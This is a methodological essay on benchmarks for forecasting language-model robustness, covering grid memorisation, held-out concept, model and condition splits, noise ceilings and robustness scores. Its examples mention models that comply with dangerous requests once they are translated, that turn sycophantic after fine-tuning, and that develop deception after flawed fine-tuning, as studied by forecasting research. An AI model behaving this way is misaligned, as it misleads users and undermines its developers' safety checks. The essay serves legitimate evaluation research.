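# Benchmarks for predicting model robustness: how to tell transfer from memorising the evaluation grid

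## Predicting robustness across a grid, and how a predictor can memorise it

Robustness is the degree to which an AI model's behaviour stays the same when circumstances change. A model that lacks it may refuse dangerous requests in English but comply once someone translates them, or may start flattering its users after a developer trains it further on new data. A robustness predictor is a rule that estimates how a model will behave under a given condition, using information available before anyone measures the behaviour under that condition. Some predictors are regressions on a few numbers, and others are large language models that read a description of the case and reply with a probability. A benchmark for robustness predictors is a set of cases with measured outcomes that researchers use to fit predictors and compare their forecasts.

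A predictor can do well on a benchmark by finding a relation between a case's features and its fragility that will hold for untested cases. It can also do well by learning which behaviours in the table tend to score low and which models tend to score high, and the final score may look the same either way.

### Why anyone wants a forecast

Measuring robustness is expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one sweep of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs over 9 models and 9 benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost above $2,200 for a single pass of the most expensive model over one software-engineering benchmark, and a development cycle can involve dozens of passes. Robustness studies multiply these costs because they repeat the evaluation for every paraphrase, language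 or round of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset). *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent on eight benchmarks. At that price, testing six agents under five conditions would cost about $24,000.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that training data with a narrow flaw can make a model misbehave broadly. Developers now discover such misbehaviour by training the model and then auditing it. Repeated safety training after the audit is slow and can overfit to the evaluations that caught the failure. Chen and colleagues test forecasters that take a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode such as deception, and return the probability that the fine-tuning would meaningfully increase that failure. If such forecasts were accurate, a developer could change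 the data before creating a misaligned model.

### What a grid looks like

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, built a small grid by damaging text passages in six ways and running them through six small language models. At a damage rate of 30 per cent, GPT-2's output diverged from its output on clean text by 0.883 for random characters, 0.796 for keyboard typos and 0.387 for shuffled tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), on a scale where 0 means identical output. These results give some evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that typos are a harsh condition for every model, because the pattern of divergence across types of damage was only partly consistent across the six models.

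In its full form, an evaluation grid is a table of robustness scores with three axes, which are concept, model and condition. Many studies of model behaviour use all three. The concept is the behaviour, property or topic being tested, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, or a trait that researchers steer a model towards. The condition is the change under which researchers test the concept, such as a paraphrase, another language, fine-tuning or image corruption. Each cell records the score for one concept, one model and one condition.

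Chen and colleagues' benchmark covers 16 failure modes (the concepts), 32 fine-tuning datasets (the conditions) and 17 models. A full grid would have 8,704 cells, but theirs has more than 5,000, mainly because fine-tuning every model on every dataset was the most resource-intensive part of building it.

### An invented grid for the arithmetic

Nobody knows the exact make-up of a measured grid, so worked arithmetic calls for an invented one. The example grid has 40 concepts, 6 models and 5 conditions, which gives 40 × 6 × 5 = 1,200 cells. None of its scores comes from a real experiment. Each is a sum:

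score = overall mean + concept effect + model effect + condition effect + residual

Each effect is a fixed number of points added wherever its concept, model or condition appears. The residual is the part of a cell's score that the other terms in the sum don't account for. It includes measurement noise and any real peculiarity, for example if only one model stops refusing when the request is in Welsh. Suppose the scores have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10 points, so their variance is 100. The variance then divides as follows.

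| Part of the score | Number of values | Share of variance | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept effect | 40 | 0.50 | 7.1 |
| Model effect | 6 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| Condition effect | 5 | 0.15 | 3.9 |
| Residual | 1,200 | 0.15 | 3.9 |

The variance in real grids may divide differently. Chen and colleagues ran a similar decomposition on their training cells, where the outcome is whether a failure emerged. They attributed 0.08 of the variance to the failure mode, 0.33 to the dataset, 0.19 to the model and 0.40 to the interaction of model and dataset. These shares are descriptive ceilings, because the group averages came from the same cells they were meant to explain, and the interaction share also includes label noise. In the example grid, the concept explains much more of the variance and much less is left unexplained, so a predictor that only looks up each concept's average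 will do better on it than on Chen and colleagues' grid.

### Recovering a hidden cell from its neighbours

Suppose the example grid is missing model B's sycophancy score under translation but has scores for three neighbouring cells under the same condition.

| Under translation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 74 | 69 |
| Sycophancy | 64 | hidden |

Model B scores 5 points below model A on refusal. Subtracting the same 5 points from model A's sycophancy score of 64 gives an estimate of 59. The hidden entry is 56, which is the mean of 70, minus 8 for sycophancy, minus 4 for model B, minus 3 for translation, plus a residual of 1. The 3-point error comes entirely from the residuals of the four cells, because the mean and all the effects cancel in the subtraction.

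The error shrinks as the predictor uses more neighbouring cells. Each concept fills 30 cells, so if one sycophancy cell is missing, the average of the other 29 estimates the level of sycophancy to within about a point. With all the other 1,199 cells in the grid, a predictor can explain nearly 0.85 of the variance, which is everything except the residual. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, build a working predictor of benchmark scores from the same kind of sum, with a global level, a model offset and a benchmark offset, plus a correction for patterns that the offsets miss.

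This arithmetic uses no information about what sycophancy is or why translation weakens a model's resistance to it. A flexible predictor, such as a neural network or a large set of decision trees, will learn much the same procedure without being designed to. Fitting reduces error, and in the example grid the largest single reduction comes from telling the 40 concepts apart and storing a level for each. The predictor has no stored level for a forty-first concept, so it falls back on the overall average or, worse, uses the level of whichever familiar concept has the most similar inputs.

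Grid memorisation means scoring well by learning the typical values of known concepts, models or conditions instead of a relation that holds for new ones. Transfer is accuracy on concepts, models or conditions absent from the data used to fit or select the predictor. Measuring transfer to new concepts requires a held-out concept split, which keeps every grid cell for each test concept out of both fitting and selection.

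The result of such a test is hard to guess in advance. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a predictor of whether steering, a change to a model's internal activations, will push the model's output towards a chosen concept. On new pairings of prompts with familiar concepts, and with one common way of computing the steering direction, the predictor reached a macro-F1 of around 0.8 (a classification score that weights every outcome class equally and has a maximum of 1). On 30 held-out concepts the score fell only moderately. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) reports a worse result for a classifier that used every available feature to forecast collapse in memory designs absent from its training data. Tests against shuffled data gave p-values between 0.545 and 0.871, so the classifier's accuracy was well within what chance alone would produce.

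### Three routes to memorisation

A predictor can learn the specific grid from row or column labels given as inputs, from features that reveal those labels, or through design choices tuned on the same cells used to evaluate it.

A column of names can be enough to give a predictor identity directly. A regression given the labels "sycophancy" and "model B" can use them to look up results in the table. A base rate allows a similar lookup with one number. The forecaster of Chen and colleagues includes among its inputs how often each failure mode emerged in the training cells. That number alone reaches an AUROC of 0.713 on the test cells. (AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random case in which the failure emerged above a random case in which it did not, so 0.5 is guessing.) Within a single failure mode, it scores exactly 0.500 because the base rate is the same for every dataset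 and cannot separate a harmful dataset from a harmless one. The full forecaster, which also uses a reading of the dataset, scores 0.792 within a failure mode, which the base rate cannot account for.

Names give a predictor more information when it is a language model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict benchmark scores from the results of five similar models, once with the real names of models and benchmarks and once with the names hidden. The median error was 3.50 points with names and 4.70 without. They attribute the advantage to public reputations, an understanding of what the benchmarks test, and possibly remembered leaderboard entries. Understanding what a benchmark tests might well help with a new one, whereas remembered entries would not, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

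Deleting the names is often not enough, because the remaining features may still identify each concept. Say an evaluator describes each concept in the example grid by the average length of its test prompts. If the 40 averages all differ, six yes-or-no questions about length can single out any concept, since six such questions distinguish up to 64 cases. A decision tree is built from such questions, so it can identify every concept by length alone. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) addresses a related problem. Its families of concepts differed in the number of possible answers, the size of the targets and the format of the prompts, and these differences obscured the geometric signal under study. The paper therefore used 25 controlled families, all with two possible answers.

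Even an informative feature can mislead in this way. Chen and colleagues record how often each model picks the misaligned answer before fine-tuning. Pooled over all failure modes, a higher starting rate goes with more failures afterwards. Within one failure mode the relation reverses, and the runs in which the failure emerged tended to start slightly lower. They attribute the reversal largely to their scoring, which measures emergence as a gain over the starting rate. The pooled relation arises because failure-prone behaviours also start higher. A predictor that relied on it would mostly be using the starting rate to identify the failure mode.

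Tuning on the same cells is harder to spot because the finished predictor may show no sign of it. A designer tries many feature sets and model types, keeps the combination that scores best on the grid, and reports that score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for five benchmarks whose results would predict the rest of a model's scores, and found a set with a median error of 3.93 points. They warn against treating this error as an estimate of how well that fixed set would transfer, because they chose the set using the same matrix on which they measured the error.

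The choice of predictor type can go wrong for a similar reason. Chen and colleagues' validation cells contained new datasets but only models that were also in the training data. On those cells, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks reached an AUROC of up to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for plain logistic regression. On stronger models absent from the training data, logistic regression scored 0.79 and the more flexible types scored 0.74 to 0.77. Chen and colleagues had anticipated this and chose the predictor type by leaving out one training model at a time. If they had used the validation cells instead, they would have chosen a predictor that did worse on the new models.

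### Test-set contamination is a different fault

In machine learning, memorising a test usually refers to test-set contamination, where the evaluated model's training data included the test questions, so its score overstates its ability. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, study this with pairs of language models trained identically, except that one model in each pair also saw test items, each between 1 and 256 times. They propose estimating how likely the model is to have memorised each item and adjusting its score accordingly.

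A predictor can memorise the grid even if every score in it is correct and no model was trained on the test questions. Keeping the test questions new and secret therefore doesn't prevent grid memorisation, because the predictor can memorise the scores without access to the questions.

The two faults can also occur together, and then one hides the other. If contamination inflates a model's scores throughout the grid, the inflation becomes part of that model's effect. A predictor that has memorised the grid will reproduce the inflation, and its predictions will look accurate in a test on hidden cells.

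### When fitting the grid is legitimate

A predictor meant only to fill missing cells among known rows and columns can legitimately use the typical level of each concept, model and condition. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 154 of the 240 possible pairs of training models and datasets. A team that wanted only to estimate the other 86 should use everything it knows about those models and datasets. Zeng and Papailiopoulos do this openly for public benchmark scores, with a matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks in which only 23.3 per cent of cells are filled.

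Researchers who predict whether a drug will bind to a protein already distinguish the two uses. *Drug-Target Interaction Prediction via Hierarchical Sequential Cross-Attention* (2026) has a pair-level setting, in which the drug and the protein of a test pair may each appear in training with other partners, and a cold-start setting, which holds out 20 per cent of the drugs, or of the proteins, from training entirely. A laboratory can rely on pair-level accuracy when it screens its existing drugs against well-studied proteins, but not when it screens a compound it has just synthesised.

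Even for filling gaps, the missing cells have to resemble the measured ones. In public benchmark data they often don't, because popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented, so an error rate found by hiding known scores may be lower than the error rate on cells that were never measured. A newly released model is harder still to predict because it has no scores in the matrix, whereas every model in the ordinary hidden-cell test has some, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge.

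## Stating the claim and defining the robustness score

A benchmark can only test a claim that is specific enough to fail. "Our predictor forecasts how robust language models are" names no models, no changes and no size of error, so almost any result would support it. For the example grid, a testable version might read:

The predictor takes a written description of a behaviour and a model's score for it on the original prompts, and estimates the model's score under each of the grid's five conditions. The claim is that, for behaviours outside the grid's 40 and on the same six models, the predictor's average error will be at least 1 point smaller than that of a straight line fitted to the original scores. The team will use the estimates to choose which 10 of 50 new behaviours to test by hand under translation.

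This version of the claim covers transfer to new concepts, but not to a seventh model or a sixth condition. It also lists the inputs the predictor has at prediction time, because a prediction is not useful if getting its inputs takes as much work as measuring robustness directly. Chen and colleagues withheld one such input, the numerical threshold for counting a failure, from the language models they prompted for forecasts. Computing that threshold takes six harmless fine-tuning runs on the target model.

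Which score to predict depends on the decision the prediction will inform. A developer deciding whether a model refuses often enough for release in Wales needs its refusal rate in Welsh. A team looking for the behaviours that translation damages most needs the fall from the English rate, which can be large even for a model that still refuses often in Welsh. The score is best chosen before fitting any predictor. Four candidate scores and five conditions give 20 possible headline results, and the best of them may well look good even if the predictor is worthless.

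### Four scores that can disagree

Let *a* be a model's accuracy on the original test and *s* its accuracy under the changed condition, or shifted accuracy. Accuracy here means any score where higher is better, such as a refusal rate. Suppose model A's accuracy falls from 90 to 78 and model B's falls from 60 to 50.

| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted accuracy | s | 78 | 50 | A |
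| Absolute drop | a − s | 12 | 10 | B |
| Relative drop | (a − s) / a | 13.3% | 16.7% | A |
| Effective robustness | s − β(a) | −1 | +4 | B |

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced effective robustness in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They objected that shifted accuracy mixes robustness with general ability, since a better model tends to score higher on both tests. They therefore plotted shifted against original accuracy for 78 ordinary image classifiers and fitted a line, β, that predicts a model's shifted accuracy from its original accuracy. Effective robustness is how far a model's shifted accuracy lies above or below that line. The table uses an invented line, β(a) = 1.1a − 20, which gives an expected shifted accuracy of 79 for model A and 46 for model B.

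A model can have high effective robustness without being useful. On one test of small changes between video frames, Taori and colleagues found that models trained to resist adversarial images (images altered to cause errors) were an average of 6.7 points above the line. But for one common architecture, they found that this training lowered accuracy on the changed frames by an average of 8.5 points. The models were above the line because their original accuracy had fallen too. Effective robustness also depends on which models the line was fitted to, so a benchmark should fit β on training models only and publish the fit.

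### Why a starting score predicts a drop

The drop contains the original accuracy by definition, so a predictor that includes original accuracy already has half of its target. If *a* and *s* vary equally across models and have correlation *r*, then

correlation between a and (a − s) = √((1 − r) / 2)

If *r* is 0, a model's original accuracy doesn't help predict its shifted accuracy, but the formula still gives a correlation of 0.71 between original accuracy and the drop. A researcher could report that stronger models are more fragile and that original accuracy explains half the variance in fragility, even though the correlation arises only because the drop is calculated by subtracting shifted accuracy from original accuracy.

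Suppose both accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the best available forecast of *s* is its mean. That forecast has an error variance of 100 and explains none of the variance in *s*. Subtracting it from *a* gives a forecast of the drop with errors of the same size. The drop has a variance of 200, so this forecast explains half of that variance.

Noise alone can make original accuracy correlate with the drop in accuracy. Suppose a condition has no effect, and the two scores differ only through noise, with repeated runs of the same test correlating at 0.8. Models that were lucky on the original run will then tend to fall and unlucky ones to rise, so original accuracy will correlate at 0.32 with the measured drop, even though the condition caused none. Running the original test twice removes this particular problem if one run is the predictor's input and the other is used to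 compute the drop. A simpler safeguard is to predict shifted accuracy and measure how much the predictor improves on original accuracy alone.

### How well ordinary accuracy already predicts

Original accuracy is often very hard to improve on as a predictor of accuracy on data from a different source. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each on data like its training data and on data from a different source. They plotted the two accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches out the values near 0 and 100 per cent. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a straight line explained 99.5 per cent of the variance in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test. The figure was 98.4 per cent for satellite photographs from later years.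 Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

The line fits poorly for some changes to the data. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95 per cent original accuracy scored between about 50 per cent, which is guessing, and 95 per cent. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to the CIFAR-10 images, the line explained only 44 per cent of the variance, compared with 93 per cent when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. In their theoretical model, the linear relationship holds when the direction of the change is unrelated to the models, but fails when an adversary who knows the models picks the change. This gives some reason to doubt that original accuracy would predict resistance to targeted attacks as well as it predicts performance on a fresh test set.

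A larger test found the line less often. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned over 31,000 image networks and compared their accuracy on original and shifted data across 172 pairs of datasets. Some pairs showed a rising line, and none showed a falling one. In the other pairs, models with nearly identical original accuracy had very different shifted accuracy, every model failed after the shift, or there was no visible pattern.

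Even so, original accuracy was the best predictor they could compute from a single dataset. For each pair of datasets, they fitted a line predicting shifted accuracy from original accuracy, then correlated the residuals with the other candidate predictors. Measures such as resistance to adversarial images added little. Accuracy on other shifted datasets added a good deal, so measuring a model under one real change can help predict its accuracy under another.

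*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar check to features of a language model's internal geometry. One feature is the effective rank of the final layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions its activations use. It had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the model's loss on computer code, which was outside the model's usual data. After a linear fit removed the part explained by loss on the usual data, the correlation was 0.002. If a benchmark reported only the 0.83, effective rank would seem to add information beyond that loss.

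Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) make the boldest version of the argument in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They ran nine open-weight language models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, under 24 combinations of paraphrase, number of worked examples, random noise and sampling temperature. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Accuracy explained 92.4 per cent of the variance in this robustness score, and they concluded that measuring and improving robustness separately may deserve less effort.

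I don't think the figure supports quite that much.

The 92.4 per cent figure pools all 54 pairs of model and dataset, and average accuracy on the datasets ranges from 45 per cent for graduate-level science questions to 97 per cent for film reviews. A predictor based only on how easy each dataset is would capture much of the same relation. Within a dataset, accuracy can be a poor guide to robustness. On one set of yes-or-no questions, two models differed in accuracy by one point, but one answered 78 per cent of the questions consistently and the other 56 per cent.

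The two quantities also overlap, because a model that is always right is always consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore calculate how often a model with the same accuracy would agree with itself if its errors fell at random. For the film reviews, the calculated rate is 33 to 54 per cent and the measured rate is 81 to 94 per cent, so the overlap doesn't account for all of the consistency.

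### Pooled correlations can hide reversals

Original and shifted accuracy can have a strong positive relation overall even when the relation is negative on most of the shifted examples. Suppose that with each extra point of original accuracy, a model's accuracy falls by 0.2 points on three-quarters of the shifted examples and rises by 2 points on the remaining quarter. Its overall shifted accuracy then rises by 0.35 points.

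Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for shifted examples on which better models did worse. They trained hundreds to thousands of models per dataset, used some to select the examples, and checked the selection on others. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between original and shifted accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 X-rays, but −0.60 on a selected 55,000. For wildlife photographs from a new location, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a selected subset of about 16 per cent.

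A search for reversals might find them in any data, so the controls matter. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The reversal also persisted, though with a different strength, when the models used for selection and checking came from separate architecture families. But the check used new models on the same selected images, so it doesn't show whether anyone could describe these images well enough to recognise new ones of the same kind. The effect also varied by dataset. For a set of sketches, the reversed subset was only 6 per cent of the images, and vision-language models used without further training showed positive correlations on the selected images throughout.

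Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause such a reversal, making the correlation negative.

The part of robustness that accuracy doesn't predict may not be a single quantity. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on seven other datasets during training. They removed the part of each score that accuracy on the original task predicted, then correlated the remainders. The same two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. A claim about robustness in general therefore needs evidence from several conditions, and a claim tested only on paraphrases should be limited to robustness to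 paraphrase.

### Noise and the highest reachable score

Even a perfect predictor will miss some of a measured score, because part of it is chance. Treat each measured score as a true score, meaning the average over endless repeated runs, plus noise. Reliability is the share of the variance that belongs to the true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of measured scores

Running every cell twice is enough to estimate the reliability. Subtracting one run from the other cancels the true score and leaves the noise from both runs, so the noise variance is half the variance of the differences. If the differences in the example grid have a variance of 20, the noise variance is 10. The total variance is 100, so the reliability is 0.90.

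This sets the noise ceiling, the highest score any predictor could reach. A forecast made before the run can't account for that run's random noise, so its mean squared error is its mean squared error in predicting the true score plus the noise variance, and can't fall below 10. The highest possible R² (the share of variance explained) is 1 − 10/100 = 0.90, equal to the reliability, and the highest possible correlation is its square root, 0.95. A predictor that has memorised the grid explains nearly 0.85 of the variance, so it is close to the ceiling without having learned anything that transfers.

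Averaging several runs per cell raises the ceiling because it divides the noise variance by the number of runs. With five runs, the noise variance falls to 2 while the true variance stays at 90, so the ceiling rises to 0.98.

The ceiling on explainable variance is much lower for drops. Suppose the original scores in the example grid follow the same sum as the shifted ones, with independent residuals. Within one condition, subtracting one score from the other cancels the concept and model effects, leaving only the difference between the residuals. That difference has a variance of 30, of which 20 is noise, so no predictor could explain more than a third of the variance in the single-run drop, even though both scores are reliable. The subtraction does remove the general levels that a memorising predictor relies on, but a team that chooses the drop for this reason will need more runs per cell.

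Repeated runs reveal only some of the noise. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two prompt templates. They divide the variance of a benchmark score as follows:

variance of score = (σ² + μ/R) / N

Here *N* is the number of problems, *R* the number of runs, σ² the variance in success rate between problems, and μ the average variance between runs of the same problem. More runs shrink only the second term. For the median model, unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by just 14 per cent, because models got the same result on all five runs for about 80 per cent of problems. Zhou and colleagues used a low sampling temperature, and a higher one would probably make repetition more useful. They found that two or three runs were enough to estimate both terms.

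Which terms count as noise depends on the claim. Suppose a model refuses 70 per cent of 100 prompts, with σ² = 0.16 and μ = 0.05. If the claim is about those exact prompts, only μ counts, and the standard error of a single run is 2.2 points. If the claim is about refusal in general, σ² counts too, because the choice of prompts affects the result, and the standard error is 4.6 points. Averaging five runs reduces these errors to 1.0 and 4.1 points. A ceiling estimated by rerunning the same prompts is therefore too high for a claim about refusal in general, and a second set of prompts gives a better estimate.

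The opposite mistake is to count real differences as noise. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) separates real differences from noise by averaging the variance between runs within each benchmark. It keeps this average separate from a pooled measure, which mostly reflects uneven performance across benchmarks. In the example grid, pooling everything would treat the concept effect as noise and make the ceiling look far too low.

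A language model that grades the answers adds errors of its own, and using more prompts won't average them out. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that with a single judge, reliability levelled off below 0.8 on every benchmark plotted, however many items were added. Adding a second judge helped far more than adding items. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, a single judge needed 153 items to match two judges with 30. The scoring key can also add noise. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that if a task has several legitimate answers and the benchmark accepts only one, drawn at random, scores from two independent runs can't correlate perfectly.

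### Floors, ceilings and yes-or-no labels

A model whose accuracy starts near chance has little room to fall. On a two-choice test, where guessing scores 50 per cent, a model with 55 per cent accuracy can lose only 5 points before it is guessing, so it will look more robust than a model that falls from 90 to 80. Measuring the drop as a share of accuracy above chance corrects part of this. A fall from 60 to 55 is a drop of 8 per cent in raw accuracy but 50 per cent in accuracy above chance.

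The correction can't reveal differences in robustness among models that all score near chance or near the maximum. In Boglioni and colleagues' experiments, one model scored 86.0 per cent on one shifted dataset and 49.7 per cent on another, where guessing scores 50. In Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' study, all nine models scored between 95 and 97 per cent on film reviews. Easier questions may reveal differences near chance, and harder questions may reveal them near the maximum. Otherwise, the benchmark should exclude such cells by a rule based on original scores and fixed in advance, and should report how many it excluded.

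Floors also distort effective robustness. Taori and colleagues tested models on ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because one network, ResNet-50, had misclassified them. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger ones, so the relation between standard accuracy and ImageNet-A accuracy had a sharp bend. Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines on either side of the bend, because the residuals from a single line would have mostly reflected the bend rather than robustness.

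Many benchmarks turn the score into a label, such as "robust" for 65 points or more. A small error can then change the label of a cell near the threshold. With the example grid's noise variance of 10, a cell with a true score of 66 has a 38 per cent chance of being labelled fragile after a single run, whereas for a true score of 75 the chance is below 1 in 1,000. If many cells lie near the threshold, even a predictor that predicted every true score exactly would get a substantial share of the labels wrong.

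Statistical significance alone is a poor threshold because, with enough questions, even a trivial change will be significant, so Chen and colleagues' label also requires a minimum size of shift. Predicting the continuous score and applying the threshold afterwards is safer. If the team needs to make a yes-or-no decision, it should base the threshold on that decision, fix it before fitting, and repeat the analysis with slightly higher and lower values to see whether the ranking of predictors changes.

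## Holding out concepts, models and conditions

The example claim in the previous section was about behaviours outside the grid's 40, so testing it means hiding whole behaviours from the predictor. In general, the split, the rule that divides the grid into training and test cells, limits what a team can claim from a good result.

### How well names alone can do

Suppose a predictor receives only the names of the concept, model and condition. It predicts the overall mean plus the exact effect of each name that appears in its training cells, and adds nothing for a new name. On the example grid, its error for a new concept is that concept's effect plus the residual. These have variances of 50 and 15, so the R² over all test cells pooled is 1 − 65/100 = 0.35. The same calculation gives the best possible score from names alone on the other splits.

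| Absent from the training cells | Highest R² from names alone | Claim the split can test |
|---|---|---|
| Random cells | 0.85 | The predictor fills gaps in this grid |
| Some pairings of concept and condition | 0.85 | It works for known parts in new combinations |
| Concepts | 0.35 | It works for new behaviours on known models and conditions |
| Models | 0.65 | It works for new models |
| Conditions | 0.70 | It works for new kinds of change |
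| Models and conditions | 0.50 | It works for known behaviours when the model and the change are both new |
| Concepts and conditions | 0.20 | It works for new behaviours under new changes |
| Concepts and models | 0.15 | It works for new behaviours on new models |
| All three | 0 | It works when nothing is familiar |

A predictor with real information about a new behaviour can exceed these figures, and the next section covers by how much.

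Hiding concepts lowers a lookup's score the most here because concepts account for half of the variance. In Chen and colleagues' grid, the fine-tuning dataset explained much more of the variance than the failure mode did, so hiding datasets would lower a lookup's score more than hiding failure modes. A team should work out the best score a lookup can reach on each split of its own grid before it calls any split demanding.

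The table assumes the predictor uses the exact overall mean. A real predictor estimates the mean from its training cells, and with only six models, holding one out shifts the estimate. If the held-out model's effect is *m*, the other five average −*m*/5, so the prediction is off by 1.2*m*. The error variance from the model effect rises from 20 to 28.8, and the ceiling for new models falls from 0.65 to 0.56. When all three axes are new, the same shift pushes R² below 0.

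Pooling matters even more. Within one new concept, the concept effect is a constant, so it doesn't change the correlation between predictions and scores. The squared correlation there is 35/50 = 0.70. A paper that averages within-concept correlations could therefore report 0.70 for the same predictor that scores 0.35 in the table.

### Random cells and new combinations

If an evaluator hides a random fifth of the example grid, the test set will contain no new concepts, because the chance that all 30 cells of a given concept are hidden is effectively zero (0.2^30).

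A stricter split hides every cell for certain pairings. It might hide sycophancy under translation for all six models, but leave sycophancy under paraphrase and refusal under translation in the training data. This matters when effects don't simply add up. Of the 15 points of residual variance in the example grid, 10 are noise and 5 are real peculiarities. Suppose those 5 all come from pairings of concept and condition, perhaps because translation makes every model unusually sycophantic. When cells are held out at random, a predictor can learn this from the other five models and reach an R² of 0.90, but when the split hides the pairing for all six, the ceiling is 0.85 again.

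In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) built a system that estimates a classifier's accuracy on new combinations of image changes, such as blur, zoom and brightness. With three changes, each at a severity from 0 to 5, there are 216 possible tests, of which 1 has no change, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have three. The system runs the 91 tests with at most two changes and predicts the results of the other 125, which cuts the number of model runs by 58 per cent.

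If the changes acted independently, multiplying the accuracies under each change might be enough to predict accuracy under all of them. A classifier with 90 per cent accuracy under one change, 80 under another and 70 under a third would then have 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4 per cent under all three. But this rule counts the classifier's ordinary errors three times. If a classifier is 95 per cent accurate and three changes have no effect on it, the rule predicts 86 per cent instead of 95. Changes also interact, so Arif and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the results of the simpler tests.

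Over 90 per cent of the forest's errors across all 216 tests were within 0.1, on a scale where accuracy runs from 0 to 1, but 91 of those tests were used for training. The tests in which all three changes had a severity of at least 3 are a better guide, because the forest was trained on none of them. On those tests, the error in average accuracy reached 0.109 for the worst of five tasks. A random forest can't predict an accuracy below the lowest in its training data, and accuracy tends to fall further as changes accumulate, so the forest will probably overestimate accuracy for the harshest combinations.

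Arif and colleagues also compared their plan with training on the same number of tests drawn at random from the whole space. Training on the simpler tests gave lower errors, both with three changes and with four. So predicting complex cases from simple ones can be easier than predicting random cells from other random cells, if the simple ones are informative enough. But each forest covered only one classifier, so the results don't support claims about a new classifier or a new kind of change.

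### New parts in paired-input prediction

Biologists who predict whether two proteins bind have a similar problem. Each case is a pair, and one protein can appear in many pairs. These biologists often use cross-validation, which divides the data into parts called folds and tests on each fold in turn after fitting to the rest. With random folds, both proteins in nearly every test pair also appear in the training data.

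Yungki Park and Edward Marcotte proposed in 2012 that researchers report results separately for three classes of test protein pairs. In class C1, both proteins also occur in training pairs. In C2 only one does, and in C3 neither does. *SPRINT*, which presents a program for predicting protein interactions, compares five methods on Park and Marcotte's data. Scores on C1 were very similar to those under ordinary cross-validation, but scores on C2 were lower, and those on C3 were lower still. For another method, *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* reports an AUROC on yeast proteins of 0.82 under ordinary cross-validation, 0.82 on C1, 0.62 on C2 and 0.61 on C3. This method is not far above guessing when at least one protein is absent from the training pairs, so the cross-validation score alone would give too favourable an impression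 of it.

Drug research needs four classes of pairs because drugs and proteins are different kinds of thing. *Predicting drug-target interactions by dual-network integrated logistic matrix factorization* uses these four: both known, only the drug new, only the protein new, and both new. An evaluation grid has three axes (concepts, models and conditions), each of which can be known or new, so it has eight classes.

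Researchers still do not apply these distinctions consistently. In *Toward more realistic drug–target interaction predictions*, Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues (2014) objected that researchers often tested their models in settings too simple to reflect real use. *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* (2026) finds that many multi-input association tasks still lack standard, unbiased tests, which leads to inflated claims.

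The general method is block cross-validation, also called grouped cross-validation. Measurements often come in clusters, such as repeated tests of one person or readings from neighbouring field sites. The evaluator moves whole clusters into the test set, so that no test case is closely related to a training case. When the example grid is split by concept, each cluster is the 30 cells of one concept.

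The number of clusters then limits the precision of the result, however many cells each contains. Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Fold*, trained networks to detect movements of facial muscles and always tested them on new people. They varied only how people were assigned to three folds. The share of samples showing one common movement ranged from 60 to 72 per cent across folds. For a rare movement, the F1 score of the same type of network ranged from 0.10 to 0.32.

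Hinduja and colleagues put the average 95 per cent margin at ±0.065, which is wider than the 0.041 gap between the best and worst published methods they list. That margin applies to single folds and single movements, whereas published scores usually average over both and are probably less uncertain. Uncertainty is still a problem with a grid of 40 concepts, because a fold of 8 may by chance contain mostly robust behaviours.

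### New models and new conditions

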